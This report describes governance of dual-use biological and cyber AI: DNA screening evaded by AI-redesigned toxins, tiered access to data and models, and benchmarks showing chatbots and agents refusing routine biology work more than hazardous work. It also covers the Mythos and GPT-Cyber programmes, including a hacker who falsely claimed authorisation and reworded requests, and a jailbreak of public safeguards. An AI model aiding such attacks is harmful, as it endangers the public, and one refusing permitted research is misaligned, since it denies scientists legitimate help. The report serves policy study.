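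| Date | What happened | Who learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2023 | Redesigned ricin passed screening, and toolmakers wrote the first patches within about two weeks | Twist, IDT, workshop attendees and trusted contacts, some in government |
| July 2024 | The team shared a broader fix and details of the flaw | Synthesis companies worldwide, through their consortium |
| December 2024 | A first version of the paper appeared without the most sensitive details | The public |
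| October 2025 | *Science* published the study with more of the data | The public, with some material restricted |

As in the software cases that Shevlane and Dafoe describe, secrecy was worth the trouble because companies could install a fix within weeks.

Diggans would like the exercise repeated every six months, because the design models in the study were already two years old when it was published. Alexanian, the technical lead at a biosecurity non-profit, wants AI developers to have a standing way to warn screening companies before publishing such a discovery.

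### Open design models, closed screening tools

Microsoft's researchers could begin without asking anyone for access because the protein design models were open. Attackers had the same models, so the models alone gave the defenders no head start. The defenders had an advantage because they looked for gaps in the screening first and could see whether the software caught each variant.

Horvitz and Wittmann needed permission to test that software, and they dealt directly with chief executives and chief scientists at the synthesis companies. A chief scientific officer at Microsoft can get such a meeting fairly easily, but a graduate student with the same finding might have had more trouble.

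The case supports the idea that defenders benefit from access to the attacker's model. It provides no direct evidence that withholding a model harms defence, because the developers didn't withhold these models. If they had, attackers would also have found the disguise harder to produce, and the flaw might have mattered less until someone built an open equivalent.

Jaime Yassif of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit, thinks protections should be built into the design models. Wittmann would rather concentrate on the whole system around them. He argues that a person can look at a generated picture and decide that a model shouldn't produce it, but can't do the same with a protein sequence. He also says that designing a medicine requires much the same abilities as designing a toxin.

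### Who gets the restricted data

The team asked governments, biosecurity organisations and policy experts what it should publish. Some thought the possible consequences were so catastrophic that the team should share nothing, while others said nobody could build defences without the details. The team withheld some details when it submitted the paper to *Science*, but the peer reviewers asked for them.

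They settled on a third party, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), the Geneva non-profit where Alexanian works. For each item, they asked whether publication would make an attack easier than it already was with open tools. This let them publish a good deal that the 2024 version had left out. They placed the rest with IBBIS in three tiers:

| Restricted material | Why the authors withheld it |
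|---|---|
| The redesigned protein sequences | They might save an attacker the work of generating them |
| The sequences with the screening results | They also show which ones got through |
| The code | It provides the whole process ready-made |

The screening results may be the most useful part to an attacker who has already generated some variants. Without the results, the attacker would have to guess which variants would pass screening, and each wrong guess could put a flagged order on record under the customer's name.

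Applicants tell IBBIS who they are, where they work and what they want the material for. A committee of biosecurity experts decides, and successful applicants sign an agreement that includes a duty of confidentiality, according to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*. Alexanian says the aim is to admit most people who have a reason to see the data and either a recognised institution or a good explanation for not having one. IBBIS tells rejected applicants why and lets them respond. It can release material once the danger has passed, and there is a plan for another organisation to take over if IBBIS closes.

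The arrangement improves on the GPT-2 agreements in one respect, since the company that did the research doesn't decide who may check it. The scheme is only partly independent, because Alexanian is a co-author of the study and Microsoft pays for the scheme. But the money is an endowment, which should give Microsoft less influence than it would have if IBBIS had to renew a grant every year.

Horvitz believes this is the first time a leading journal has formally accepted tiered access to hazardous information. The 2024 version held back more, but Alexanian says that people who had read many warnings about AI and biosecurity still found it more convincing than the others because it contained data. David Relman of Stanford University praised the work but said it left him wondering what people were supposed to do about a problem that was accelerating.

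Outsiders who want to check the 97% figure or test a new screening tool on the same variants must apply first. Whether that is a small delay or a real barrier depends on how quickly the committee works and whom it turns away. IBBIS also controls access to the supplementary data from the 2026 follow-up, so a growing share of the evidence on screening now requires the same committee's approval to see.

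### Screening by predicted function

The patches still check for resemblance, but more flexibly. Abel and colleagues, who include Horvitz, Wittmann and staff of several screening companies, want software that also predicts what a protein does. Predicting the function of any protein is too hard for now, but a synthesis company can ask the narrower question of whether it can rule out one particular harmful function for the protein ordered.

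A small model for the family of toxins that includes ricin might classify an ordered protein as almost certainly lacking the harmful function, probably having it, or unclear because the evidence is weak. A person would review the order in the last two cases.

The researchers think this is feasible because working proteins are rare. Even for a simple task such as binding to another molecule, fewer than one sequence in 100 billion may work. The sequences that work have to satisfy the same physical and chemical constraints. A model can learn these constraints, and they should still apply when a sequence looks unfamiliar.

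False alarms could become a problem as the number of models grows. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company runs 50 specialist models and each wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless orders. If their mistakes are independent, the share of harmless orders that at least one model flags is

1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 4.9%

That would mean reviewing almost one in 20 harmless orders. Abel and colleagues therefore hope to move gradually towards more general models that combine several predicted properties.

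Training toxin detectors raises the same difficulty that Anthropic had with its misuse classifiers, which needed examples of harmful answers. A detector has to learn from harmless proteins and from toxins, including altered toxins that still work. Data on which changes leave a toxin active would also help someone trying to disguise one. Other researchers want to withhold this sort of biological data, yet the defence may depend on it.

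Abel and colleagues would start with toxins that the scientific literature already describes in detail, where a few more variants add little danger. For riskier functions, they propose splitting access. Developers at secure institutions would see the training data. Trusted synthesis companies and makers of screening tools would receive the finished model's weights, and everyone else would send sequences to a service. A company could then screen its orders without seeing the dangerous examples. The weights would still need protection from people who want to test designs in private.

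Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026) are more pessimistic in *Know Your Scientist*. They consider reliable function prediction out of reach and would focus instead on vetting the people who use biological AI models. Their objection is strongest for new kinds of threat, which have no known function to look for, and weaker for familiar toxins, where Abel and colleagues want to begin.

So far the argument is mostly about future screening systems. Some current tools include elements of function prediction, but Wittmann et al. (2026) write that no screening system built around function prediction is ready for use. The tests such a system would have to pass are also unfinished. *BioFirewall* (2026) describes work on common standards through a consortium linked to IBBIS, and on comparing tools against a reference dataset from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

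### The 2026 American rules

Better screening software helps only at companies that use it, and some DNA sellers don't screen orders at all. On 5 November 2026 the US government issued a policy that requires screening, which had been voluntary, for federally funded research. These researchers must buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from approved suppliers, which must verify customers and screen orders. The policy takes effect in stages over 340 days, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (Wang, 2026), a *China Science Daily* article based on reporting by *Science*.

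Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress. He doubts that NIST, which must implement much of the policy, will get enough money to do so on time. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology also supports the policy but finds some of its key terms vague. He hopes suppliers will extend the checks to all customers, since the rules cover only federally funded researchers.

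Congress could extend the requirement beyond federal grantees, and NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* points out that the text needed to do this already exists. An open letter published by GEN asks Congress to make screening and record-keeping mandatory during the current session. Hopkins (2026) argues in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that American rules could also influence foreign companies that want to sell to American laboratories, which might spread screening faster than an international agreement would.

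The funder Sentinel Bio has set targets for 2030 that could be used to judge whether DNA order screening works. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (2026), it calls for more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and for 90% to identify dangerous sequences correctly in realistic red-teaming. It also wants companies and governments to limit what they disclose so that attackers can't tell which suppliers are weakest. That is sensible for security, but customers and the public would have to trust whoever sees the individual results.

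Older benchtop machines remain a gap because the new policy covers only newly made devices. It encourages manufacturers to buy back or exchange older ones but doesn't require it. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University says people can also modify DNA in many ways without ordering it from scratch. She considers screening necessary but would also spend more on vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would help in a natural pandemic too.

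## Biological AI models: who may use them for research and defence

DNA order screening is meant to stop people from making something dangerous. Other proposals would act earlier by limiting who can use the AI models that could help design it. But vaccine researchers need the same models. Predictions of how a new virus may change can help them see which mutations might let the virus escape existing antibodies, so they can update a vaccine in time. Someone who wanted to make the virus more dangerous could use the same predictions to choose which changes to make.

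Developers, funders and governments can restrict either the data that such models learn from or the models themselves.

### Models trained without viruses

Evo 2, from the Arc Institute and its partners, predicts the next letter of a DNA sequence much as a language model predicts the next word. It learned from 9.3 trillion letters of DNA from all domains of life. The team published the weights, code and training data. The team excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (animals, plants, fungi and others) from that data to keep an open model from helping anyone design human viruses.

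The omission clearly weakened the model, as Brixi, Durrant and colleagues report in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*. They compared its scores with laboratory measurements of how well many slightly altered versions of a protein work. A model that has learned useful biology should assign lower probability to the versions that work badly. Evo 2 did about as well as the best comparable models on bacterial and human proteins, but on proteins from viruses that infect humans, its scores had no correlation with the measurements.

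EvolutionaryScale took a similar approach with ESM3, a model that designs proteins. It removed viral data from the smaller version it published openly, and offers ESM3 itself through its own service. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues write in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) that leaving out viral proteins noticeably reduced ESM3's performance on virus-related tests.

Leaving data out of pretraining is the most durable safeguard found so far for open-weight models, but further training can undo it, according to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026). A vaccine researcher who downloads a model filtered this way loses as much capability as an attacker does. *Responsible AI in biotechnology* notes that some experts also doubt that filtering limits dangerous abilities much, because design methods often rely on unrelated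 or widely available data.

### Biosecurity Data Levels

Each developer currently makes this choice alone, and data that one developer leaves out usually remain on the web for others. Jassi Pannu of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security told Axios, in *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026), that legitimate researchers should have access to such data but nobody should simply post them online. In February 2026, *Science* published a proposal by Pannu, Doni Bloomfield and others to control the riskiest new data at the source. The proposal sorts data into five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs) according to what a model could learn from them. The table follows the more detailed account by Bloomfield and colleagues.

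| Level | What a model could learn | Conditions of access |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not listed below, which covers the vast majority of biological data | None |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed access, with logs and download limits |
| BDL-2 | How viruses that could cause pandemics in animals jump between species, survive outside a host or escape diagnostic tests | Proof of identity and a hardware key |
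| BDL-3 | How human viruses spread, cause disease, and resist immunity and medicines | Approval for a particular use, normally inside a secure computing environment |
| BDL-4 | What makes variants of potential pandemic viruses more dangerous than the known natural ones | Screening in advance, and closer monitoring inside the secure environment |

In the secure environments, researchers would send their code to the data instead of taking a copy, and only results that pass a check could leave. England's OpenSAFELY already works this way with health records. For the most hazardous data, the weights of any model trained in the environment would also have to stay there. Training models there would require much more computing power than health research usually does, so Bloomfield and colleagues want the US Congress to pay for a shared platform that small laboratories could use.

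The proposal is also meant to protect legitimate researchers from slow or arbitrary decisions. Committees at the US National Institutes of Health can take months to decide on requests for human genetic data, and applicants have little chance of appeal. An independent Pathogen Data Board would write specific rules, and researchers would get a guaranteed deadline for decisions and a right to appeal. The rules would apply to all scientists, not just those with federal funding. They would not cover existing data, which is sensible because people already have copies.

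Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the system. They assume that the most useful data for an attacker are those linking a virus's genes to measured effects, such as how easily it spreads. But several models already predict how well a virus will do from its sequence alone. If that approach keeps improving, the strictest controls could end up on the wrong data. Yassif, whose organisation NTI also favours tiered access to data, considers it an open question whether controls on human pathogens alone would be enough.

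The controls could also interfere with the response to a pandemic. The World Health Organization regards sharing pathogen genomes as crucial for detecting and responding to outbreaks, and Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions for any pathogen causing a significant outbreak. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) points out that this exception would have been hard to time. Scientists shared the first genome of the new coronavirus on 10 January 2020, and within weeks laboratories were studying how the virus binds to human cells. Vaccine makers were using this work before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March, so an expert panel would have had to recognise the emergency before anyone knew how large it was.

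The strongest objection to the proposal is probably that a slow board could delay a vaccine. Governments could fix this by leaving data on any newly discovered human virus open until the board decides to restrict it. The drawback is that some dangerous data would get out before the board acted.

A less obvious drawback of restricting data is that it would hinder people who test models. *The time window before biological AI spreads* warns that outsiders who can't see the data behind a model can't easily evaluate what the model might do. An independent evaluator would therefore need permission to see the restricted data as well as the model.

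### NTI's framework for restricting models

Carter and Butchello (2026) wrote *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* for NTI after interviewing developers, funders and biosecurity experts. The framework covers access to the models themselves and has four levels of risk. The conditions for access at each level depend on whether a user wants to download the whole model or send requests to a service.

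| Risk level | Example | Who could download the model | Who could use it through a service |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether a protein will bind to other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | A general model of protein or DNA sequences that nobody has validated in the laboratory | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | Redesigns a virus used in gene therapy so that it avoids existing immunity | The same, if they have a reason to use it | Identifiable, legitimate users |
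| 4, high | Learned from the genomes of high-risk pathogens, with new laboratory data to validate it | The same, if they have a specific project that requires it | The same, if they have a reason to use it |

Using a service instead of downloading the model lowers the requirements by one level because the developer can watch for unusual requests and keep the safeguards in place. A service can also help legitimate users, since many laboratories lack the computers or expertise to run a large model from its weights.

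Evo 2 seems to fit level 2 of NTI's framework, yet anyone can download it. The viruses missing from its training data might justify a lower level, but the framework would apparently have changed how at least one leading model was released.

At level 2, users would confirm an email address or phone number and show that they belong to a relevant institution or group. At level 3, the developer would also verify their identity, perhaps with a video call or a passport, and look for publications or other signs that they work in science. At level 4, the developer would examine the project, for example by checking the grant or phoning a colleague. DNA synthesis companies often ask for more than this when a customer orders something risky, including signed approval from a biosafety officer.

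These checks favour people at rich, established institutions. Several of the experts Carter and Butchello interviewed wanted more flexible criteria for newer organisations and for researchers in poorer countries, and one wanted a person, not software, to judge the evidence. Another said that some scientists may not want to identify themselves because they fear losing funding or being intimidated over their research interests. A platform run by the US government could have particular trouble attracting foreign users.

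Developers would also have to pay for all this. University laboratories build many of these models, and few have the staff to keep vetting applicants for years after a project ends. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) adds that university promotion committees have only recently begun to reward scientists for publishing code and weights, and may give no credit for a restricted release. NTI wants funders to pay for shared platforms, which would solve the staffing problem but not the career problem.

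### Universities as guarantors

Feldman and colleagues would give most of the vetting to the institutions that employ scientists. Their model is banking, where "know your customer" rules require a bank to establish who its clients are and watch for suspicious transactions. Their version has three tiers:

1. A researcher applies through a university, company or other research institution, which confirms who they are and vouches for the work. The developer decides which institutions to trust.
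2. Software compares the model's designs with known pathogens and hazardous functions. A person reviews any match that the researcher's stated purpose doesn't explain.
3. The developer looks for patterns over time, such as repeated flags or activity that doesn't fit the project.

Suppose a researcher developing an influenza vaccine generates sequences that resemble viral proteins. The software would flag them, but the reviewer would see that they fit the project and let the work continue. The reviewer would look more closely if the same sequences came from someone who had signed up to study mitochondria. This improves on filters that examine only the request, because the reviewer also knows what the user is supposed to be working on.

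The proposal is harder on people without an employer in science. An institution can sponsor an outsider, but it takes responsibility for any misuse and could lose its own access, so it has good reason to refuse anyone unusual. Feldman and colleagues would treat an institution's refusal to sponsor someone as a sign of risk. They also want developers to share lists of users who have lost access. That would stop an offender from moving to another service, but a mistaken entry could shut a scientist out of the whole field. Having a person review each case before a developer suspends anyone would help, but less than an independent appeal like the one in the BDL proposal.

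Feldman and colleagues mainly have hosted services in mind, and developers could adopt the scheme for those without waiting for a new law.

### CEPI's pandemic platform

The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine development, is about to face these choices. Its planned Pandemic Preparedness Engine would use AI agents to speed up work on a vaccine against an unknown disease, from tracking the pathogen to preparing the application to regulators. In *Biosecurity-by-Design for CEPI’s Pandemic Preparedness Engine*, Sarah Carter, who also co-wrote NTI's framework, and Olsen describe a tiered system in which users would have to pass stricter checks to reach riskier data and tools. The tiers would also protect patients' records and companies' trade secrets, so CEPI would need much of this system even without concerns about biological weapons.

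CEPI also plans conventional security measures and possibly an AI agent to monitor the system for misuse. Technical development has just begun, so these plans are not yet evidence that the approach works.

CEPI and the World Health Organization's African office discussed the platform at a workshop in Nairobi in March 2026. Participants wanted local circumstances to be considered when deciding whom to trust, and wanted governing bodies to be representative, transparent and trusted. CEPI wants to set clear and objective criteria in advance, which can conflict with considering local circumstances. For example, a rule that every user needs a biosafety committee is clear, but it could exclude a public health laboratory that is the first to see a new outbreak. It would be much easier to approve such laboratories before an emergency than to argue about their credentials during one.

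### What refusals cost biologists

General-purpose chatbots can also provide a lot of biological information, and their developers rely mainly on refusals to prevent misuse. Carter and Olsen write that managed access is spreading to some frontier models that support research. But Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) find in *BioTIER* that most policies still divide people only into insiders and the public, with little guidance on serving verified researchers.

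BioTIER tests whether models refuse the right requests. Fifteen experts at or working with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio wrote 542 prompts in three groups. Models should refuse 249 of them for all general users, answer 149 only for verified researchers, and answer 144 for anyone. The team ran each prompt ten times on each of 52 models, and a jury of three other models judged whether each reply contained the requested content.

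Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most cautious model, refusing 96.4% of the prompts in the first two groups, while DeepSeek-V3.1 refused only 5.6%. Claude also refused 23.7% of the harmless prompts, mostly ones close to a dangerous subject. Most models answered more than 98% of the harmless prompts.

This makes the burden on ordinary users look small, but the score for caution doesn't show the burden on specialists. Marshall and colleagues think a verified researcher should be able to ask 37% of the 398 prompts that count towards that score. They tested the models as the general public would find them, so a vaccine researcher without a special arrangement would get the same refusals as everyone else.

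A model can become more cautious without refusing many more harmless requests. When the team retested Gemini 3.1 Pro in July 2026, the model refused 73.5% of the dangerous and dual-use prompts, up from 45.5%, and answered almost as many harmless ones as before. Nearly all its refusals now came from a filter outside the model. Over the same period, GPT-5.5's refusal rate on the dangerous and dual-use prompts fell from 67.2% to 52.3%, so a laboratory can't assume that a model will respond to its requests the same way throughout a project.

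In *BioSecBench-Refusal*, Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026) found a much larger drawback when they tested AI agents on tasks closer to laboratory work. They adapted 61 routine tasks from published research and invented 46 others that hid a hazard, usually in an attached data file. One routine task involves designing molecules that bind to a snake toxin, as someone developing an antivenom might. In one of the tasks with a hidden hazard, the user asks for help producing a protein without mentioning that it is a toxin.

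The researchers tested 16 combinations of a model and the software that turns it into an agent. These refused between 7% and 74% of the routine tasks, and between 1% and 62% of the hazardous ones. Nearly all refused routine tasks more often than hazardous ones. Combinations that refused many tasks of one kind also refused many of the other (correlation 0.91), probably because filters were reacting to words such as "pathogen" without examining the biology. With GPT-5.5, for example, the provider's filter blocked 40% of routine tasks before they reached the model, while the model itself declined only 4%.

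The two benchmarks differ so much partly because they count different requests as legitimate. BioTIER's harmless prompts are mostly short and conceptual. The routine tasks in BioSecBench-Refusal come from real research and often involve viruses or toxins, so BioTIER's experts might have reserved some of them for verified users. Agents also work in many steps, and one refusal can end the task. If a model refused a hypothetical 2% of steps and each refusal ended the task, about a third of 20-step tasks would fail. Virologists may therefore run into these safeguards every day, though students are unlikely to notice them much.

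In LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*, co-author Patrick Boyle says his daily experience of using frontier AI for bioengineering "is one of frustration". He works at one of the two companies behind the benchmark, and both would benefit from fewer refusals, which is a reason to want an independent replication. Still, the gap between routine and hazardous tasks is too consistent to dismiss.

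Wintermute and colleagues also asked the agents to judge whether each task was acceptable instead of carrying it out. GPT-5.5 and Grok then correctly identified 14.5% to 19.6% of the hazardous tasks, compared with 13% before. The gain is small, and the sample is also small because the filters still blocked so many runs. LatchBio later reported that almost all of Grok 4.6's refusals came from the model's own reasoning, and that it did no worse on the company's other biology tests. If other developers can repeat that, biologists may get fewer pointless refusals without having to verify their identity.

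Even a better filter can't verify who is asking. *RefusalBench* (2026), which covers 19 models, argues that a model's refusal rate alone is a poor measure of its safety on biological research.

### How much the models help attackers

These drawbacks would be acceptable if refusals kept important help from people who want to cause harm. The most direct evidence is a randomised trial that Hong and colleagues published in February 2026, in which 153 novices attempted laboratory procedures relevant to virology, some with help from AI models and some without. As Marshall and colleagues summarise it, the models made no statistically significant difference overall, though there were signs that they helped with some individual steps.

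The result is somewhat reassuring about the models in the trial, but so many people in both groups failed to finish the procedures that the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. It also used models from mid-2025, which are now well out of date. In 2026, an unreleased model outscored every other model SecureBio had tested on questions about practical virology. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), every AI agent scored higher than the median human expert on three biology tasks. Those tests were done on a computer, though, and a novice with excellent advice can still fail in the lab, as many in the trial did.

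Developers are not treating the trial as conclusive either. According to Marshall and colleagues, Anthropic added stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4.8 because the model could plausibly help people with basic technical training pursue known biological weapons. Anthropic did not think it would help experts much with new ones.

Attackers can also use open-weight models. In SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, the open-weight model DeepSeek-V3.1 answered 379 of BioTIER's 398 dangerous or dual-use prompts. The jury didn't check whether the answers were correct, so this result shows how often the model answers, not how useful its answers are. The best open-weight model in the study refused less than half of the prompts. The paper puts open models only about four months behind closed ones in ability, and concludes that even the strictest closed model offers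 little practical security while capable, permissive alternatives are free.

That may be slightly overstated, since four months could matter to someone who needs the very best model. But defenders can also switch to an open model, as Hugging Face did after its break-in, with the same four-month disadvantage. Refusing everyone therefore gives defenders no advantage. Verified access would give them one, provided the checks keep out most attackers and let in a virologist from a small laboratory.

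Nobody has measured how large that advantage would be. A trial could have novices attempt harmless procedures that require similar skills, giving one group a current model with its usual safeguards and another group the same model without them. Such trials are slow and expensive, but the results would show how much protection the refusals provide, which developers need to know before they decide how many biologists to turn away.

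## Mythos and GPT-Cyber, 2026: hacking models given first to defenders

Most virologists get the same refusals from a chatbot as everyone else, but in 2026 some computer security teams got special access. Anthropic shared a model called Claude Mythos Preview with selected defenders but not the public, and OpenAI gave screened users versions of GPT that refuse less. Both companies wanted defenders to repair software before attackers had equally good models.

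### Why one skill serves both sides

A security flaw is a mistake in a program that lets someone make it do something its owner doesn't want. Attackers and the program's developers both search for such mistakes by reading the code, guessing where it might fail and testing the guess. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of the request "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from a developer who wants to fix them or from someone planning a break-in.

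A request for an exploit, a working attack that uses the flaw, doesn't show whether the person asking is an attacker or a defender either. Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026) point out in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* that defenders use exploits to prove that a flaw is serious enough to fix first. Defenders also use them to check that a patch works.

A model that sees only the request therefore has little evidence of whether it is legitimate. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a not very skilled hacker who broke into at least 14 companies with help from Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. He told the models his test was authorised. In more than 1,000 sessions, the two models flagged ten requests in total, and he got past those flags by rewording. The older models that Campbell and colleagues tested had made the opposite mistake and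 refused more often when students truthfully made the same claim.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on 7 April that the model Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws that the software's developers didn't know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic expected other AI developers to have similar models soon, and it didn't yet have safeguards good enough to release Mythos Preview.

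Anthropic gave access to Mythos to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They could send the model requests but didn't receive its weights. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits, after which participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. It also donated $4 million to open-source security organisations.

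The published examples included a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg. Automated tests had run the faulty line in FFmpeg five million times without catching the problem. Pesoli and colleagues warn against reading much into the flaws' ages, because an old flaw may be harmless, and other people may have known about it privately for years.

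For flaws that nobody had fixed yet, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from the details. Nobody can work out the flaw from the string, but once Anthropic publishes the details, anyone can check that they match what it had in April.

Anthropic published the first results on 22 May, in an update to *Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6.

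Outsiders can't check most of the partners' figures, because the details stay secret until fixes reach users. Anthropic's own scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects is more informative, since six independent security firms did most of the checking.

| Serious flaws in open-source projects, to 22 May 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Rated high or critical by Mythos Preview | 6,202 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 |
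| Real flaws among those checked | 1,587 (90.6%) |
| Confirmed as high or critical among those checked | 1,094 (62.4%) |
| High or critical flaws reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

Fewer than one in ten of the checked reports were false alarms, which is very good for this kind of work. However, Mythos often overrated the severity of flaws. The 530 reports include some that Anthropic sent unchecked because maintainers had asked for unchecked reports.

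In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including more from power, water and healthcare (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect over 100 million people.

Ten days after that announcement, many of these defenders lost access to their best model. Anthropic had just released Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, and Fable 5, a public version with safeguards. On 12 June the White House banned foreign nationals from using either model, inside or outside the United States, and Anthropic disabled both for everyone in response. According to Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, the government acted after hearing of a jailbreak of Fable's cyber safeguards. Vetted users therefore lost access because of a weakness in the public model.

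More than a hundred technology and security executives protested that the action had "taken the best models away from defenders", as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reported. The government later lifted the controls, and Anthropic restored Mythos 5 for some US organisations.

### Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI had started two months before Anthropic and opened its program to more people. It launched Trusted Access for Cyber on 5 February 2026, when its most capable hacking model was GPT-5.3-Codex. Individuals could get access by verifying their identity, companies could apply for their teams, and researchers who needed a more permissive model could ask for an invitation. OpenAI also set aside $10 million in credits for teams with a record of finding and fixing flaws in open-source software and critical infrastructure.

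In April OpenAI introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a more permissive version of GPT-5.4, and said it was expanding the scheme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (OpenAI, 2026) lists the security firms Semgrep and Trail of Bits among the first recipients of credits. The company also gave the model to the American and British government institutes that test AI systems.

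OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) set out three levels of access in May:

- Anyone could use GPT-5.5 with its ordinary safeguards, which block many security requests.
- Verified defenders got GPT-5.5 with fewer blocks, for work such as analysing malware, finding flaws and checking patches.
- A small group responsible for critical infrastructure got GPT-5.5-Cyber, which also helps with authorised attacks on the user's own systems to test their defences.

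Verified defenders still couldn't get help with stealing passwords, deploying malware or attacking other people's systems. From June, individuals using the most permissive models had to protect their accounts with a login that resists phishing. This is sensible because anyone who stole a defender's account would also get the defender's permissions.

OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse fewer requests and didn't intend it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5. So OpenAI was withholding permission to do certain work, while Anthropic in April was withholding the capability itself.

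That capability was exclusive only briefly. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 about two weeks after Anthropic announced Glasswing. Schneier (2026) noted in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* that the UK AI Security Institute found it comparable to Mythos. Some Glasswing partners had been using Mythos for several weeks before the announcement, so their lead was perhaps one or two months. The safeguards on GPT-5.5 presumably kept many attackers from making full use of it for longer than that.

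### Results without access to the model

In August both companies began to reach defenders who would never pass the vetting themselves. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) announced the expansion of a programme that lets security firms and consultancies, such as Cloudflare, IBM and Accenture, use OpenAI's models on their customers' behalf. Partners can get Daybreak Blue for most defensive work or Daybreak Red for attack testing, but their customers get no direct access to either.

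Anthropic's version is Claude Security, which scans a company's code with Mythos 5 and returns a list of flaws with suggested patches. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that the greatest risk comes from users who can steer a model directly. Someone who receives only a patch or a security alert can't then ask the model for an exploit.

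This arrangement works well for a hospital that doesn't have the staff to run a hacking model and doesn't want to run one. Some risk remains, because most companies' software contains open-source components that thousands of others also use. A dishonest customer who received a report of a flaw in one of those components would learn something about the systems of everyone else who uses it.

### Access at the end of 2026

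The two companies' schemes have become more alike. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* says that Mythos 5.2 and the public Fable 5.2, both released in November, are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic, like OpenAI, is therefore now mainly withholding permission rather than the model itself. Mythos 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, about a third of the April price. Anthropic's benchmark results include a GPT-6 Cyber, so OpenAI has continued its own line.

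Security teams apply for Mythos 5.2 through Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), which has had three tiers since 6 October:

| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to break-ins, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised attack testing, writing exploits | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, but currently longer |
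| Specialized Access | Authorised attack testing of systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

Individuals need a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations give their registration details and confirm that they protect their accounts. Those applying for Red Team Access must also carry out background checks and provide evidence of their work, such as testers' professional certificates. Anthropic and the US government jointly review applications for Specialized Access, and existing Glasswing members are moving to that tier.

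The biggest change is for people working alone. In April, Mythos was available to big companies and the foundations behind major open-source projects. Now the maintainer of a small project can apply for Defense Access and, if Anthropic keeps to its target, hear back in two days. But the applicant needs a paid account, and approved users may still get some mistaken refusals.

### Finding the same flaws with other models

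Several security companies tried to show that defenders didn't need Mythos. Anthropic had published details of flaws that were already patched, so others could check whether cheaper models would spot them.

In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort tested eight small open-weight models on a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that Anthropic had showcased, and all eight spotted it. Fort, whose company AISLE sells a competing system, concluded that the advantage lies in the system built around a model, not in the model itself.

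But his test was much easier than the original search. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that the models received detailed context, including which parts of the code to examine, a description of the flaw, and hints.

In *Needles and haystacks*, the security firm Semgrep gave models less help: a whole file and a simple instruction to find the vulnerability in it. Semgrep tested Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen 3.6-plus eight times each, and none produced a completely correct account of the OpenBSD flaw. Qwen came closest, naming the right function every time but identifying it as the main problem only once.

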